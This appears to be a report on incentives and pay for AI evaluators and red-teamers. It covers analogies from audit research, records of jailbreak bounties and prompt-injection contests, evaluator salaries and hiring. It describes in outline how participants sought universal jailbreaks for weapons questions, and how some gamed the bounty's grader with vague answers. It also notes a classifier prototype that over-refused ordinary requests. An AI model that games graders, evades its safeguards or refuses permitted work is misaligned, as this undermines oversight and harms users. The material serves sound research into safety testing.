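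Field, Lowry and Mkrtchyan (2013) found that younger firms can benefit from busy directors' advice, expertise and contacts. An AI developer might also benefit from a well-known expert who spends two afternoons a month giving advice, while the public, which needs someone to search for flaws, would get almost nothing from her. Fich and Shivdasani decline to recommend a cap on the number of board seats a director can hold, because the hope of winning more seats is one reason directors do the work.

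### Who pays the inspector, and who has been there before

Inspecting working conditions in factories is more like testing AI than serving as a director is. Inspectors visit a site briefly, look for violations and write a report. Clothing brands and other big buyers rely on these reports to judge whether a supplier employs children or locks its fire exits. The reports can be badly wrong. In 2012 a factory in Pakistan caught fire weeks after auditors had certified its working conditions, and hundreds of workers died, some trapped behind locked emergency exits and barred windows.

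Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, counted the violations reported in nearly 17,000 audits of almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries, all conducted by one of the world's largest supplier-auditing firms. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit. They also reported fewer when someone on the team had audited the same factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when all its members were men.

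A low violation count can mean a lenient audit or a good factory, which is the main weakness of all these results. Suppliers that pay for their own audits may be better run, and a factory that an auditor has visited before may have fixed the problems she found. The result on payment is easier to trust because it agrees with the Gujarat experiment, although that experiment changed several things at once.

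In the factory audits that Short and colleagues studied, auditors with more experience and training reported more violations. A veteran knows, for example, how to tell that a factory employs children when none are there on the day. Experience could instead have lowered the number of reported violations. Research on government inspectors, which Short and colleagues draw on, describes newcomers who cite every small breach because they can't tell which ones matter, and veterans who let minor ones pass. The finding is encouraging for anyone planning to train AI evaluators, since employers can provide both experience and training.

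Short and colleagues offer two explanations for the finding on returning auditors. One is that auditors become friends with the managers, which may lead to bribery. The other, which involves no dishonesty, is that people look again where they found something last time and so overlook what is new. An AI evaluator who broke a model's safeguards with fictional role-play last year may start with role-play again this year and have no time left for a method nobody has tried.

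Embedded evaluators may still need long assignments to learn a developer's systems. Short and colleagues found that inspection teams reported fewer violations whenever they included anyone from the previous visit, so one returning evaluator may be enough to steer several new ones. If a team mixes the two, it might be safer to let the newcomers search alone first and bring in the returning evaluator after they have written down their findings.

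### Staff pay and the quality of audits

The fee paid to an evaluation firm is different from the pay of the people who do the testing. *Audit Personnel Salaries and Audit Quality* (Hoopes, Merkley and colleagues, 2018) examined staff pay at large American accounting firms. Because such firms rarely publish salaries, the researchers compared their local offices using the salary figures that employers file with the US Department of Labor when they sponsor foreign workers.

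Clients of the lower-paying offices were more likely to have to restate their accounts later, meaning that the auditor had missed or let through a serious error in the published figures. This fits Herbst's experiment, in which a higher fixed wage attracted better typists. Higher salaries may also have kept experienced auditors from leaving for better-paid work in finance or industry.

Salary records don't show whether better-paid offices have more able staff or more diligent ones, so a raise might not have made the existing staff work harder. Herbst's surprise raise had no detectable effect. An office that pays well may also have larger and better-organised clients, whose accounts contain fewer errors to begin with. Restatements depend on the client's bookkeeping as well as the auditor's work, which is why Aobdia preferred inspectors' findings as a measure. And the pay of foreign staff on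 sponsored visas may differ from that of their colleagues.

The result still matters for how funders of AI evaluation spend their money. If a foundation doubles its grant and the evaluator takes on twice as many projects without raising salaries, its most capable staff have no more reason to stay than before.

### When the analyst may soon work for the client

In the ratings model of Bolton and colleagues, a credit rating agency inflates a grade to earn a fee. An individual analyst may have a different motive, since the companies and banks she deals with might later hire her and are usually richer than the agency.

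Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, studied analysts who left a rating agency to work for a company they had rated. To tell whether an analyst had been generous or the company had been sound, they compared her rating with another agency's rating of the same company at the same time, since both agencies should notice if the company's finances improve. The departing analysts' ratings of their future employers rose relative to the other agency's in the period before the move. Market measures of credit risk also indicated that these ratings had become less informative.

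The analysts did not inflate their ratings of other companies, so they were probably not just optimists by temperament. But an analyst may have sincerely admired one company, and for that reason rated it well and later took a job there. The study also can't count analysts who inflated a company's rating in the hope of a job there but never got one.

Kempf (2020), in *The Job Rating Game*, reached a more favourable view of the revolving door. She linked the careers of analysts at Moody's, one of the largest rating agencies, to the securities they had rated, mostly bundles of loans that investment banks had put together. Later losses and downgrades show fairly well whether an analyst had judged a security correctly. Analysts with more accurate records were more likely to move to investment banks, which gives an ambitious analyst a reason to rate accurately.

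Talent could also explain Kempf's result. Talented analysts rate accurately and get good job offers, so accuracy and offers would go together even if nobody worked harder in the hope of an offer. To show that the prospect of an offer improves analysts' work, a researcher has to find analysts whose chances of getting one changed for reasons unrelated to their talent.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Kempf mainly studies an analyst's record across many securities, while Cornaggia and colleagues study the few ratings that matter to one particular employer. An analyst who wants a bank to notice her can work hard on all her ratings and still be lenient toward the company that is about to hire her. If so, barring evaluators from assessing a company while they are discussing a job there would prevent most of the harm. A long ban on joining any developer would also remove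 the reason to build a good record, and might deter able people from becoming evaluators.

AI evaluators do move to developers, and the hope of such a job could still leave the public less informed. An evaluator can impress a developer, which sees her work first-hand, by finding a subtle flaw. She can impress it further by raising the flaw privately and describing it mildly in her report. Suppose the hope of a job raises her chance of finding a serious flaw from 50% to 70%, but lowers her chance of publicly reporting a flaw she has found from 90% to 60%. The developer learns of more flaws, but the chance that a flaw reaches the public falls slightly, from 45% to 42%.

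### What AI evaluation lacks

Directors, factory inspectors, accountants and rating analysts are supposed to meet their professional or legal duties regardless of pay, but their work varied with prestige, competing commitments, the source of the fee, salaries or the prospect of a job. No single study proves this, but each faces a different main objection, and the Gujarat and Prolific experiments support the findings on who pays and how much. AI evaluators are probably not an exception.

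How strongly AI evaluators respond is much harder to guess, because several of these incentives depend on public records that AI evaluation doesn't produce. A director cares about a prestigious seat partly because the company must name her if she misses too many board meetings, and because everyone can see how the company performs. The rating analysts Kempf studied could build a record of accuracy because loans default on known dates. An AI evaluator who has searched carelessly for three years may have a record that looks the same as a careful evaluator's.

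Most AI evaluators also have less formal power. They can only write a report, while a board can dismiss the chief executive and a big buyer can drop a factory that fails an inspection. AI has no exact equivalent of that buyer, which pays for the inspection, has its own reputation to protect and would rather hear bad news early. Large corporate customers or insurers could play that role if they commissioned their own tests of AI models.

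Factory auditors work from a code of conduct, so researchers can count violations and compare 17,000 reports. AI evaluators look for failures that nobody has listed, and there are still too few evaluators for a study as large as those of directors or inspectors.

Cornaggia and colleagues' method would be the easiest to borrow. It requires two organisations to assess the same thing at the same time and publish comparable results. If pairs of evaluators regularly tested the same version of a model, a researcher could later check whether those who went on to join the developer had been more lenient than their counterparts. Because there are so few evaluators, it would probably take years of job moves to distinguish leniency from chance.

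## Records of AI bounties, contests and paid red-team panels

Thousands of people have tried to break AI models for wages or prizes, and several organisers have published how many took part, what they earned and what they found. These records are direct evidence about red-teamers, whereas the evidence on directors and factory inspectors applies only by analogy. But no organiser randomly assigned people to different kinds of pay, so a difference in results between two exercises may come from the model, the task or the participants rather than the pay.

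### Crowdworkers paid by the task

Anthropic ran one of the early large exercises. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 324 American crowdworkers who tried to make a chatbot say harmful things. Most came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk and earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations. They could finish at least two sets an hour, so they made at least $15 an hour. Another 17 people, hired through the freelance site Upwork, earned $20 an hour.

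Mechanical Turk workers were paid by the number of attempts they made, whether or not the attempts succeeded. Some wrote one fill-in template and changed a word or two each time, which Ganguli and colleagues attributed to the incentive to finish more tasks per hour.

About 50 workers, or 15% of the total, made roughly 80% of the 38,961 attempts, which is more than 600 each, compared with about 30 each for the rest. The researchers estimated skill separately from volume and found that some workers were much more effective than others. But paying them by result would have been difficult, because reviewers who reread 1,000 of the conversations often disagreed about which attacks had succeeded.

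### Anthropic's bounty and public challenge

Anthropic later paid red-teamers by result, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting past a model's safeguards on nearly every question in a dangerous field. They attacked a version of its Claude model guarded by classifiers, separate models that read the questions and answers and block dangerous ones. They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and their payment rose with the number answered.

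*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that 800 people applied. An older Claude model scored their written answers for effort, skill and ethics, and Anthropic invited 405 people, nearly all of them through this process. Of those invited, 183 became active. They filed 113 reports, of which 85 counted, and nobody got all ten answers. Anthropic paid $95,000.

The researchers estimated working time from usage logs, which they calibrated against a survey of participants. Their best estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% range of 3,242 to 7,417. That is about 26 hours per active participant, at average pay of about $20 an hour ($13 to $29 across the range). Participants may have overstated their hours in the survey, in which case they earned more per hour.

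In February 2025 Anthropic opened a newer version of the system to anyone for a week. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. There were no prizes until the third day, when Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to get through all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Nobody succeeded in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total.

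If the challenge had ended after five days, Anthropic could truthfully have reported that hundreds of people had failed to beat the system. For comparison, SecureBio had four days with the Astra model. The prizes may not have caused the late successes, since people had also had longer to learn how the system behaved.

### Gray Swan's contests

The largest published contest ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, organised it with the UK AI Security Institute. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to make AI agents break their rules, and more than 62,000 of those attempts succeeded. The contest covered 44 tasks and 22 models. Prizes rewarded the total number of successes, speed, and being the first to break a model.

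OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped fund the $171,800 prize pool for the contest described in Gray Swan's *Agent Red Teaming*, but the paper lists experts from the British and American government institutes as the judges. Software judged each entry first, and people at the institutes handled appeals that needed a closer look. Entrants therefore didn't need a developer to agree that its own model had failed.

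A three-week follow-up had $40,000 in prizes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, count 464 participants, 271,588 attempts and 8,648 successes against 13 models. They named each model and published its attack success rate, from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gray Swan has since made the contest recurring, with rounds in April, June, July and August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection. Reflection is also helping to sponsor a new three-week public bounty.

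| Exercise | Participants | Recorded effort | Money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic crowdworkers (2022) | 324 | 38,961 attempts | $15 an hour or more | Workers rated their own success |
| Anthropic bounty | 183 active | About 4,720 hours | $95,000 (about $20 an hour) | 85 valid reports, no universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic public challenge (2025) | 339 | About 3,700 hours | $55,000 (about $15 an hour) | 4 entrants answered everything, 1 with a universal jailbreak |
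| Gray Swan agent contest (2025) | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million attempts | $171,800 (about $86 a person) | Over 62,000 successes |
| Gray Swan follow-up | 464 | 271,588 attempts | $40,000 (about $86 a person) | 8,648 successes |

### Who works for this money

An average of $15 to $20 an hour is far below what a skilled security tester can earn elsewhere, but Anthropic's invited group included university professors, experienced contractors and full-time bounty hunters as well as beginners. The more experienced participants may have expected to earn more than the average, or wanted something besides the money.

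Organisers also offer rewards other than cash. Dziemian (2024), in *Ultimate Jailbreaking Championship 2024*, promised winners of an earlier Gray Swan contest priority consideration for jobs and internships at the company. Microsoft's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge LLMail-Inject* (2024) invited the winning teams to present at an academic conference. Only the top four teams shared the $10,000 prize, so the conference slot was probably worth more than the cash to many entrants. Such rewards mean most to people who are not yet well known, as Holmstrom's account of careers would predict.

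Sign-up figures overstate how many people searched for flaws. Fewer than half of Anthropic's invited red-teamers became active. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day contest in which 504 people registered and 217 took part. About 98% of the active players solved the easiest task, and about 34% solved the last one.

Successes are also concentrated among a few participants. Only four of the 339 participants in Anthropic's public challenge, about 1%, answered every question, and Dziemian and colleagues believe that a small number of skilled people had a disproportionate influence on their results. So an open contest can find exceptional red-teamers, but most participants add little on the hardest problems. None of these organisers published what participants could earn elsewhere, so it is unclear whether the winners were unusually good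 or gave up little income by taking part.

A wide crowd can be useful for other reasons. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes an American government exercise that enrolled 457 people and opened its qualifying round to any adult US resident. The organisers wanted participants from many backgrounds, partly to give the public a role in governing AI, and screening for hacking skill would have defeated that purpose.

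### Easy targets and repeated findings

Red-teamers who are paid by result look for whatever the payer counts as a success. In Anthropic's bounty, software compared each answer with a list of key facts and accepted it if it scored at least half as well as an answer from an unguarded model. The best-scoring reports mostly exploited this grading method, and Anthropic paid people for doing so. Some participants got long, vague answers that mentioned enough of the listed facts to pass but would have been little use to someone building a weapon. Sharma and colleagues concluded that grading was the weakest part of the system.

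The threshold may also have led people to stop too early. An answer earned its payment with half the detail, so nobody had a financial reason to seek the rest. Sharma and colleagues accept that larger incentives might have produced stronger attacks. Success also varied widely by question, with more than 30 reports answering the easiest and only four answering the hardest.

The success count from Gray Swan's large contest includes a lot of repetition. With 44 tasks and 22 models, there were at most 968 combinations to break, so the 62,000 successes average at least 64 per combination. Some of that repetition is useful, because a developer can train a model on many versions of the same attack. But the total doesn't measure how many different weaknesses people found. The follow-up removed duplicates only when exactly the same text had been used against the same model on the same task, so an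 attack with one word changed counted as new.

Paying only the first person to find a flaw avoids paying for it twice, but leaves later finders unpaid. In its public challenge, Anthropic also paid the two successful entrants who had won neither of the announced prizes. They couldn't have counted on that money when they decided how long to search.

Some areas attract no effort. Among the nearly 39,000 attempts in the 2022 exercise, Ganguli and colleagues saw none that involved writing computer code, and Anthropic's own staff had found types of attack that no crowdworker tried. To test how much the organiser's wording matters, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran 22,500 simulated attacks in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, with an AI attacker following 45 versions of the instructions. Including examples of harm was associated with more successful attacks, and including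 formal definitions of harm with fewer. People may react differently from an AI attacker, but the result is a reason not to compare success counts from exercises that used different instructions.

### Hours that found nothing

Bounty hunters who fail usually have nothing to submit, so reports alone don't show whether they tried. At least 98 of the 183 active participants in Anthropic's bounty had no report that counted. Their work is on record only because Anthropic owned the system they attacked and could examine its logs.

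In AI bounties, a developer or contest platform can count failed attempts, as Gray Swan did, unlike in many software bounties, where people search on their own machines. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes grew roughly in line with attempts throughout the contest, which a list of successful attacks could not have shown. This suggests that the crowd was far from running out of ways to break the models.

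Even good logs can leave out people who tried and failed. Anthropic's chart for its public challenge shows all 339 participants passing the first question, so the count may exclude anyone who didn't pass it.

Total hours can also mislead. The bounty's 4,720 hours came from 183 people who worked an average of 26 hours each, and many of them presumably began with the same obvious ideas. A small team working together for the same total would have repeated less and gone further. The total also applies only to the version tested, a prototype so cautious that it would have refused about 44% of ordinary users' requests. The public challenge tested a far less restrictive version and produced a universal jailbreak in fewer hours. The bounty's clean result clearly did not carry over to the newer version, but the comparison doesn't prove that this version was weaker, because the two exercises used different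 questions and different crowds.

### Changes to bounties in 2026

Anthropic raised its top prize for universal jailbreaks from $15,000 in its first round to $25,000 in its second. The second round began with people from the first, according to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. That is a sensible way to find able red-teamers, because the company had already seen them work.

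OpenAI's offers follow the same trend. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) promised $25,000 to the first person to get answers to ten dangerous biology and chemistry questions with one prompt, and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several prompts. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (April 2026) offered the same top prize for only five questions, with smaller awards at the company's discretion. OpenAI then turned this into an ongoing private programme, the *Bio Bug Bounty*, and raised the top reward to $50,000.

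A specialist who could earn $200 an hour would give up $5,200 by spending 26 hours on such a bounty, the average time spent on Anthropic's. A $25,000 prize is therefore worth pursuing for the money only if she has at least a 21% chance of winning it. At $50,000 she needs about 10%. Under the effort model, prizes should also grow as flaws become rarer, though developers may have offered bigger prizes simply because they had more money to spend.

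OpenAI also runs a public bounty for other safety problems, such as outsiders tricking its agents into leaking a user's data. Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* gives the top reward as $7,500, for serious problems that a reporter can reproduce consistently and suggest how to fix. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* excludes general jailbreaks with no demonstrable effect on safety. These conditions keep out trivial complaints, but they also favour isolated faults with a known fix over troubling patterns of behaviour that nobody yet knows how to fix, even though those patterns may matter more.

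Anthropic now runs a continuing bounty for universal jailbreaks in its released models. It also runs a bounty for ordinary security flaws, and in May 2026 it closed its separate channel for disclosing such flaws and sent reporters to the bounty instead (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic does not pay for reports that lack the detail needed to reproduce the problem.

### Experts paid by the hour

OpenAI announced its Red Teaming Network in September 2023 as a standing pool of outside experts. People apply with details of their field, OpenAI selects members, and it calls on some of them when it wants a particular model tested. It pays members for the projects they join. OpenAI told applicants that they could commit as little as five to ten hours a year and that project work is often covered by non-disclosure agreements or kept confidential indefinitely. Members can still publish their other research.

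The Financial Times reported in 2023 that experts who tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release each spent 10 to 40 hours on the work over several months, and that most of those it interviewed earned about $100 an hour. At that rate, the $95,000 Anthropic spent on its bounty would have bought 950 hours, about a fifth of the time the bounty hunters spent.

Experts may still be worth their higher price. Ganguli and colleagues noticed that some crowdworkers asked the chatbot for bomb-making instructions but may not have known enough to judge the answers, and suggested bringing in specialist organisations. A contest can do without experts only if the organiser has already written down what a dangerous answer contains. Experts can also explain why an odd result matters, which bounties seldom reward.

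Hourly pay, like a flat fee, gives the expert no financial reason to search hard. The developer could learn a good deal about her effort from her usage logs, as Anthropic did with its bounty. But under a confidentiality agreement, the public can't see the logs and may not learn what she found.

Contests also restrict information, but readers learn more from them than from a panel whose findings go only to the developer. Gray Swan gave each developer the successful attacks on its own models and sent the full data to the British and American government institutes. It withheld most of the attacks from the public but published how often each model failed.

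A developer can use more than one method. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) credit red-teamers organised through HackerOne, a company that runs bounties, with testing newer versions of Anthropic's filters. They also credit the two government institutes and the research organisation FAR.AI with this testing.

### Floods of AI-written reports

A bounty open to anyone attracts people who hope to be paid for guesses, and AI has made guesses easy to produce. The best-documented case is curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, spent years complaining about confident AI-written reports of security flaws that did not exist. He asked submitters to declare whether they had used AI, but after a few reports they stopped admitting it. Banning them failed because they could open new accounts.

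Curl stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026. ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped* quotes Stenberg as saying his main aim was to "remove the incentive" for badly researched reports. He hoped people would still report real flaws without pay.

This is adverse selection among the people submitting reports. Suppose an AI-written report takes $1 worth of the sender's time and has a 0.5% chance of winning a $1,000 bounty. The sender gains $4 on average by submitting it, while the project has to check about 200 such reports to find one real flaw. If each check takes an hour, the project spends much more on checking than on the bounty. Careful researchers then wait longer for an answer and have more reason to go elsewhere.

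A $10 deposit, refunded only for valid reports, would make that sender's guess unprofitable. A careful researcher who is right half the time would lose an average of $5 from the deposit, against an expected bounty of $500. But some people who don't care about the bounty would keep a flaw to themselves rather than pay to report it.

Banning AI assistance would lose useful reports. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* gives Stenberg's estimate that more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports had led to corrections. He writes on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that the poor reports gave way to "high quality chaos" from about March 2026. Ending the bounty may have deterred people who were submitting guesses, or AI tools may have improved enough to find real flaws. Both changes came within a few months, so curl's experience can't show which mattered more. Useful reports continued without a bounty, so this is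 possible at least for a famous project where finding a flaw brings some prestige.

Google has also changed its programmes. SecurityWeek reports that it is shifting rewards towards complex flaws in how software handles memory, and that it temporarily stopped accepting product reports in its open-source programme. A flood of poor reports is only one possible reason for the pause.

Bounties for jailbreaks are easier to protect from invalid reports. Participants in Anthropic's bounty had to supply message identifiers, which let the company retrieve the exact conversation and grade it again. Of the 113 reports, 26 were inapplicable or addressed the wrong subject, which is a nuisance but far from overwhelming. But participants had first passed a screening, and the bounty took place before the AI tools of 2026. An open call for unexpected or subtle misbehaviour would be much harder to protect,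 because a person has to read each report and decide whether it means anything.

### Testing without an invitation

Researchers who test a released model on their own initiative have no client to please, so they should be among the freest to report what they find. But they are unpaid and have little protection. A developer's terms of service may forbid attempts to get around its safeguards, and the developer can close the account of anyone who tries. Some researchers also worry about being sued under American laws against unauthorised computer access and bypassing technical locks.

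A red-teamer and a criminal can look much the same in the logs. Anthropic counted people as active in its bounty only after its classifiers had blocked them at least three times. When discussing its public challenge, it said that outside such a test it could watch for users who repeatedly set off the classifiers and investigate them. This is a reasonable defence against misuse, but an uninvited researcher becomes more likely to lose her account the more thoroughly she searches. In the effort model, this risk makes each hour of searching less worthwhile, so she stops sooner or never starts.

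*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers make two promises to researchers who act in good faith and follow rules for disclosing flaws. Under the legal safe harbor, the developer would not sue them. Under the technical safe harbor, it would not suspend their accounts for the research, and would either let a trusted outside body approve researchers or give suspended researchers a fair appeal.

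The second promise may matter more in daily work, since a developer can close an account in seconds and seldom needs to go to court. It is also harder to keep, because people with bad intentions would claim to be researchers if developers accepted everyone's word. Longpre and colleagues would have someone else approve researchers, since developers could use that power to turn away their critics.

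Bug bounties already offer some legal protection. HackerOne lists the disclosure channel that Anthropic closed in May 2026 as covered by a general safe harbor, but the separate entry for AI safe harbor is blank. A blank entry doesn't mean that protection was refused. The difference between general and AI safe harbor matters because a promise written for people who break into computers may not clearly cover someone who uses an ordinary account to persuade a model to give dangerous advice.

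A safe harbor would make it less risky for outsiders to look for flaws, but it would not pay them. It would most help people who already want to do the work, such as salaried academics and students trying to build a reputation. It would not give them access to unreleased models, and a developer's promise of protection cannot bind prosecutors or other companies whose systems a test involves.

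## Surveys and hiring data: how AI evaluators are recruited

Contests accept anyone who enters, but organisations that test unreleased models have to hire people, and they compete for them with the developers whose models they test. The testing organisations' job advertisements are the best public record of what they offer. But an advertised salary range covers people of very different seniority and doesn't show where most salaries fall.

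### What evaluators earn

In June 2026, METR (2026) advertised a base salary of $285,548 to $503,116 for technical staff to run and improve its evaluations, and was willing to pay well above that for exceptional researchers. A few months earlier, METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research* listing had offered $250,000 to $450,000, so the bottom of the range rose by 14% and the top by 12%. By August, METR's *Platform Engineer, Application Security* listing offered up to $579,000.

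Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI systems behave in use, pays similar salaries. Its *Research Scientist/Research Engineer* job listing gives a range of $250,000 to $500,000. Apollo Research offers less, according to a September 2026 listing on the *Opportunities Board* of Effective Altruism, a movement that encourages people to choose careers by how much good they can do.

| Employer and job | Date | Advertised salary |
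|---|---|---|
| METR, research engineer | 2024 | $180,000–$420,000 |
| METR, researcher | March 2026 | $250,000–$450,000 |
| METR, technical staff | June 2026 | $285,548–$503,116 |
| Transluce, engineer measuring AI behaviour | Mid-2026 | $310,000–$500,000 |
| Apollo Research, research scientist, San Francisco | September 2026 | $204,000–$385,000 |
| Apollo Research, research scientist, London | September 2026 | £136,000–£258,000 |

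The UK AI Security Institute has paid much less than Apollo. In 2025 it advertised most technical salaries at between £65,000 and £145,000, so the top of its range was only slightly above the bottom of Apollo's London range a year later.

Base pay at the American nonprofits is close to what developers pay for similar work. METR's *Careers* page describes its base salaries as competitive with those of the top AI labs, and the one large public comparison supports this. In December 2025, OpenAI offered $555,000 plus equity for a head of preparedness to lead its own assessment of dangerous capabilities. The salary was about 10% above the top of METR's June range, and the OpenAI job carried far more responsibility.

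Unlike AI developers, nonprofits can't offer equity. In an older notice to potential applicants, METR, a nonprofit, calls its pay competitive with Bay Area technology jobs "excluding equity". Suppose a developer and a nonprofit both offer a tester a $400,000 salary, and the developer adds shares worth $600,000 a year. She will choose the nonprofit only if she values its work at $600,000 a year more than the developer's. She may count the shares at half their stated value because she can't sell them yet, which lowers that figure to $300,000. If the company's value then doubles, the figure returns to $600,000, even though neither employer has changed its offer.

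Apollo Research (2026) has moved closer to the developers' model. In January it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, which can make profits for investors while pursuing a stated public purpose. It argued that a nonprofit would struggle to meet the growing demand for its evaluations, and it raised money from investors to build products that monitor AI agents. Such a company can compete for staff more easily because it can pay them partly in shares. But the shares are worth more if the company keeps its customers, and Apollo wants leading AI agent developers to be among the first customers for its products. An evaluator who owned shares would have a personal stake in the client rent. Apollo has reserved one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission first.

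### More money than people

METR had 20 employees in March 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. CNBC reported that it still had fewer than 50 full-time staff by October 2026. In November, its website listed 25 technical staff and seven operations staff, as well as leadership and policy staff.

Funding grew much faster. CNBC puts METR's new commitments at around $71 million over six months of 2026, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. If METR had 50 staff, each earning about $394,000, the midpoint of its June range, salaries would total just under $20 million a year. The new money alone would cover that for three and a half years, excluding benefits and computing costs. Beth Barnes, METR's founder and chief executive, told Business Insider that the organisation was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised, according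 to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

Other evaluators have expanded faster from a smaller base. Vals AI, which builds tests of how well models do industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Transluce advertised for an operations manager to help it grow from 15 employees to more than 30. But a larger staff doesn't always include more people who can search for dangerous flaws. Someone who measures how well a model handles an industry's routine tasks may not know how to get past its safeguards on biological weapons.

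Evaluators need more staff even for the tests they already know how to run. In an August 2026 job advertisement, *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, METR acknowledges that it doesn't yet run its evaluations with the scale, reliability and speed that a formal role in regulation would require.

AI evaluators also have to retain their staff. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that several employees of the UK AI Security Institute had gone on sick leave because of stress, according to Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*. Sources blamed an intense schedule of testing unreleased models and worry about how quickly the technology was advancing. The report relies on a few people's accounts and gives no resignation rate. If the accounts are accurate, longer testing periods might do more than higher pay to retain testers.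 Losing experienced testers could mean finding fewer problems, since factory auditors with more experience reported more violations in Short and colleagues' study.

### Routes into the work

There is no standard training for AI evaluators. Some come from the developers. Barnes, for example, spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and has also worked at DeepMind. Others come from academic or nonprofit research. Megan Kinniment, a METR researcher, studied physics and then spent time at the Centre on Long-Term Risk and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, according to her MATS profile. She now mentors for MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety with established researchers. Evaluators who mentor can watch a possible recruit work for weeks, which gives them a better view of that person than an interview does.

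Apollo has advertised on the Effective Altruism Forum for engineers to run tests on the major developers' models every couple of weeks. Such sites reach people who already care about AI risk and are therefore more likely to accept a job without lab equity. These sites are less likely to reach fraud investigators or hospital safety inspectors who have never heard of effective altruism.

Security testers can show their skills before they apply for a job. On an older hiring page, METR invited people to try its bounty for designing test tasks and said it might consider those who did especially well for full-time jobs. Gray Swan similarly offers contest winners priority for jobs. A developer can also get evaluators from a consultancy, as Anthropic did with Accenture's Faculty. This is quick because the consultancy already employs the staff, but the consultancy decides whom to send, and the developer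 has to give them access.

### No agreed credential

AI auditing had no equivalent of an accountant's licence when researchers first surveyed the field. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations that audited algorithms or did closely related work. They received 152 responses to an anonymous survey of this group and interviewed ten leaders in the field. They found that auditors lacked widely used standards, which made it hard to verify a claim that a system had passed an audit. They recommended a formal way of assessing auditors, and possibly accreditation.

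The researchers chose whom to include in the catalogue, and about 35% of those people responded. People with strong views on how the field should develop were probably more likely to reply. Those who audit quietly for corporate clients may not have been in the catalogue.

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to get a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor. The law created demand for auditors before there was agreement on who qualified as one. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved in these audits. The interviewees disagreed widely about what made an auditor legitimate, and the law's definition of independence did not resolve this. Auditors also had trouble getting the data they needed from companies.

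Sixteen interviews can show that practitioners disagreed, but not how many took each side. The answers also warrant some caution because auditors have a commercial interest in the rules. An established firm may sincerely want accreditation to keep out incompetent auditors, but it would also profit from having fewer competitors.

Semafor's *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* (2023) describes the founding of the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors, which planned a code of conduct, training courses and eventually a certificate. Its founders included academics, a former Twitter executive and Shea Brown, who ran an auditing firm and taught astrophysics. They wanted auditors to answer to the public or a regulator and to have no financial ties to the companies they examined. Several founders accepted that auditing health insurance decisions would require different methods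 from auditing car insurance prices. A general certificate might therefore show that an auditor understands conflicts of interest, but not that she can find flaws in a particular system.

These studies cover people who audit hiring tools and other algorithms, mostly for bias. The newer accounts from people who test the most advanced models for dangerous abilities come from journalists' interviews, such as those in Axios about short testing periods and in the Financial Times about stress. Journalists tend to hear from people with a complaint, so their reports are better evidence that a problem exists than of how common it is. In a short anonymous survey, researchers could ask the few hundred full-time evaluators how many hours they spent on their last assessment, whether they stopped early and whether a developer asked them to soften a finding.

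### Choosing by work test

With no credential to rely on, METR judges researcher candidates mainly by work tests, according to its job advertisement. METR says the process usually includes a coding exercise, take-home tests, interviews and a trial of about two days at its office, and that it pays for the tests and the trial. This approach fits Herbst's finding that background information did little to identify the better typists. It also avoids rejecting good red-teamers because they learned their skills outside a university.

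METR's older notice describes a longer process, with up to three work tests, ideally followed by a trial of one to four weeks. An employer learns much more from a month's trial than from two days, but the longer trial deters people who would have to leave another job to take part. Person B in the effort model, who earns $400 an hour, gives up $6,400 over two eight-hour days and $64,000 over four 40-hour weeks. A short trial is therefore more likely to attract people with high outside earnings, unless the employer pays close to their usual rate.

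Trials measure ability better than they measure how hard someone works unobserved. A candidate for a $400,000 job will work hard for two days while her future colleagues watch, but she may work less hard a year later, on the ninth day of searching without finding anything. A longer trial helps a little, because extra effort is harder to keep up for a month. An employer could learn more by occasionally giving its staff models with hidden flaws, as described earlier for outside evaluators.

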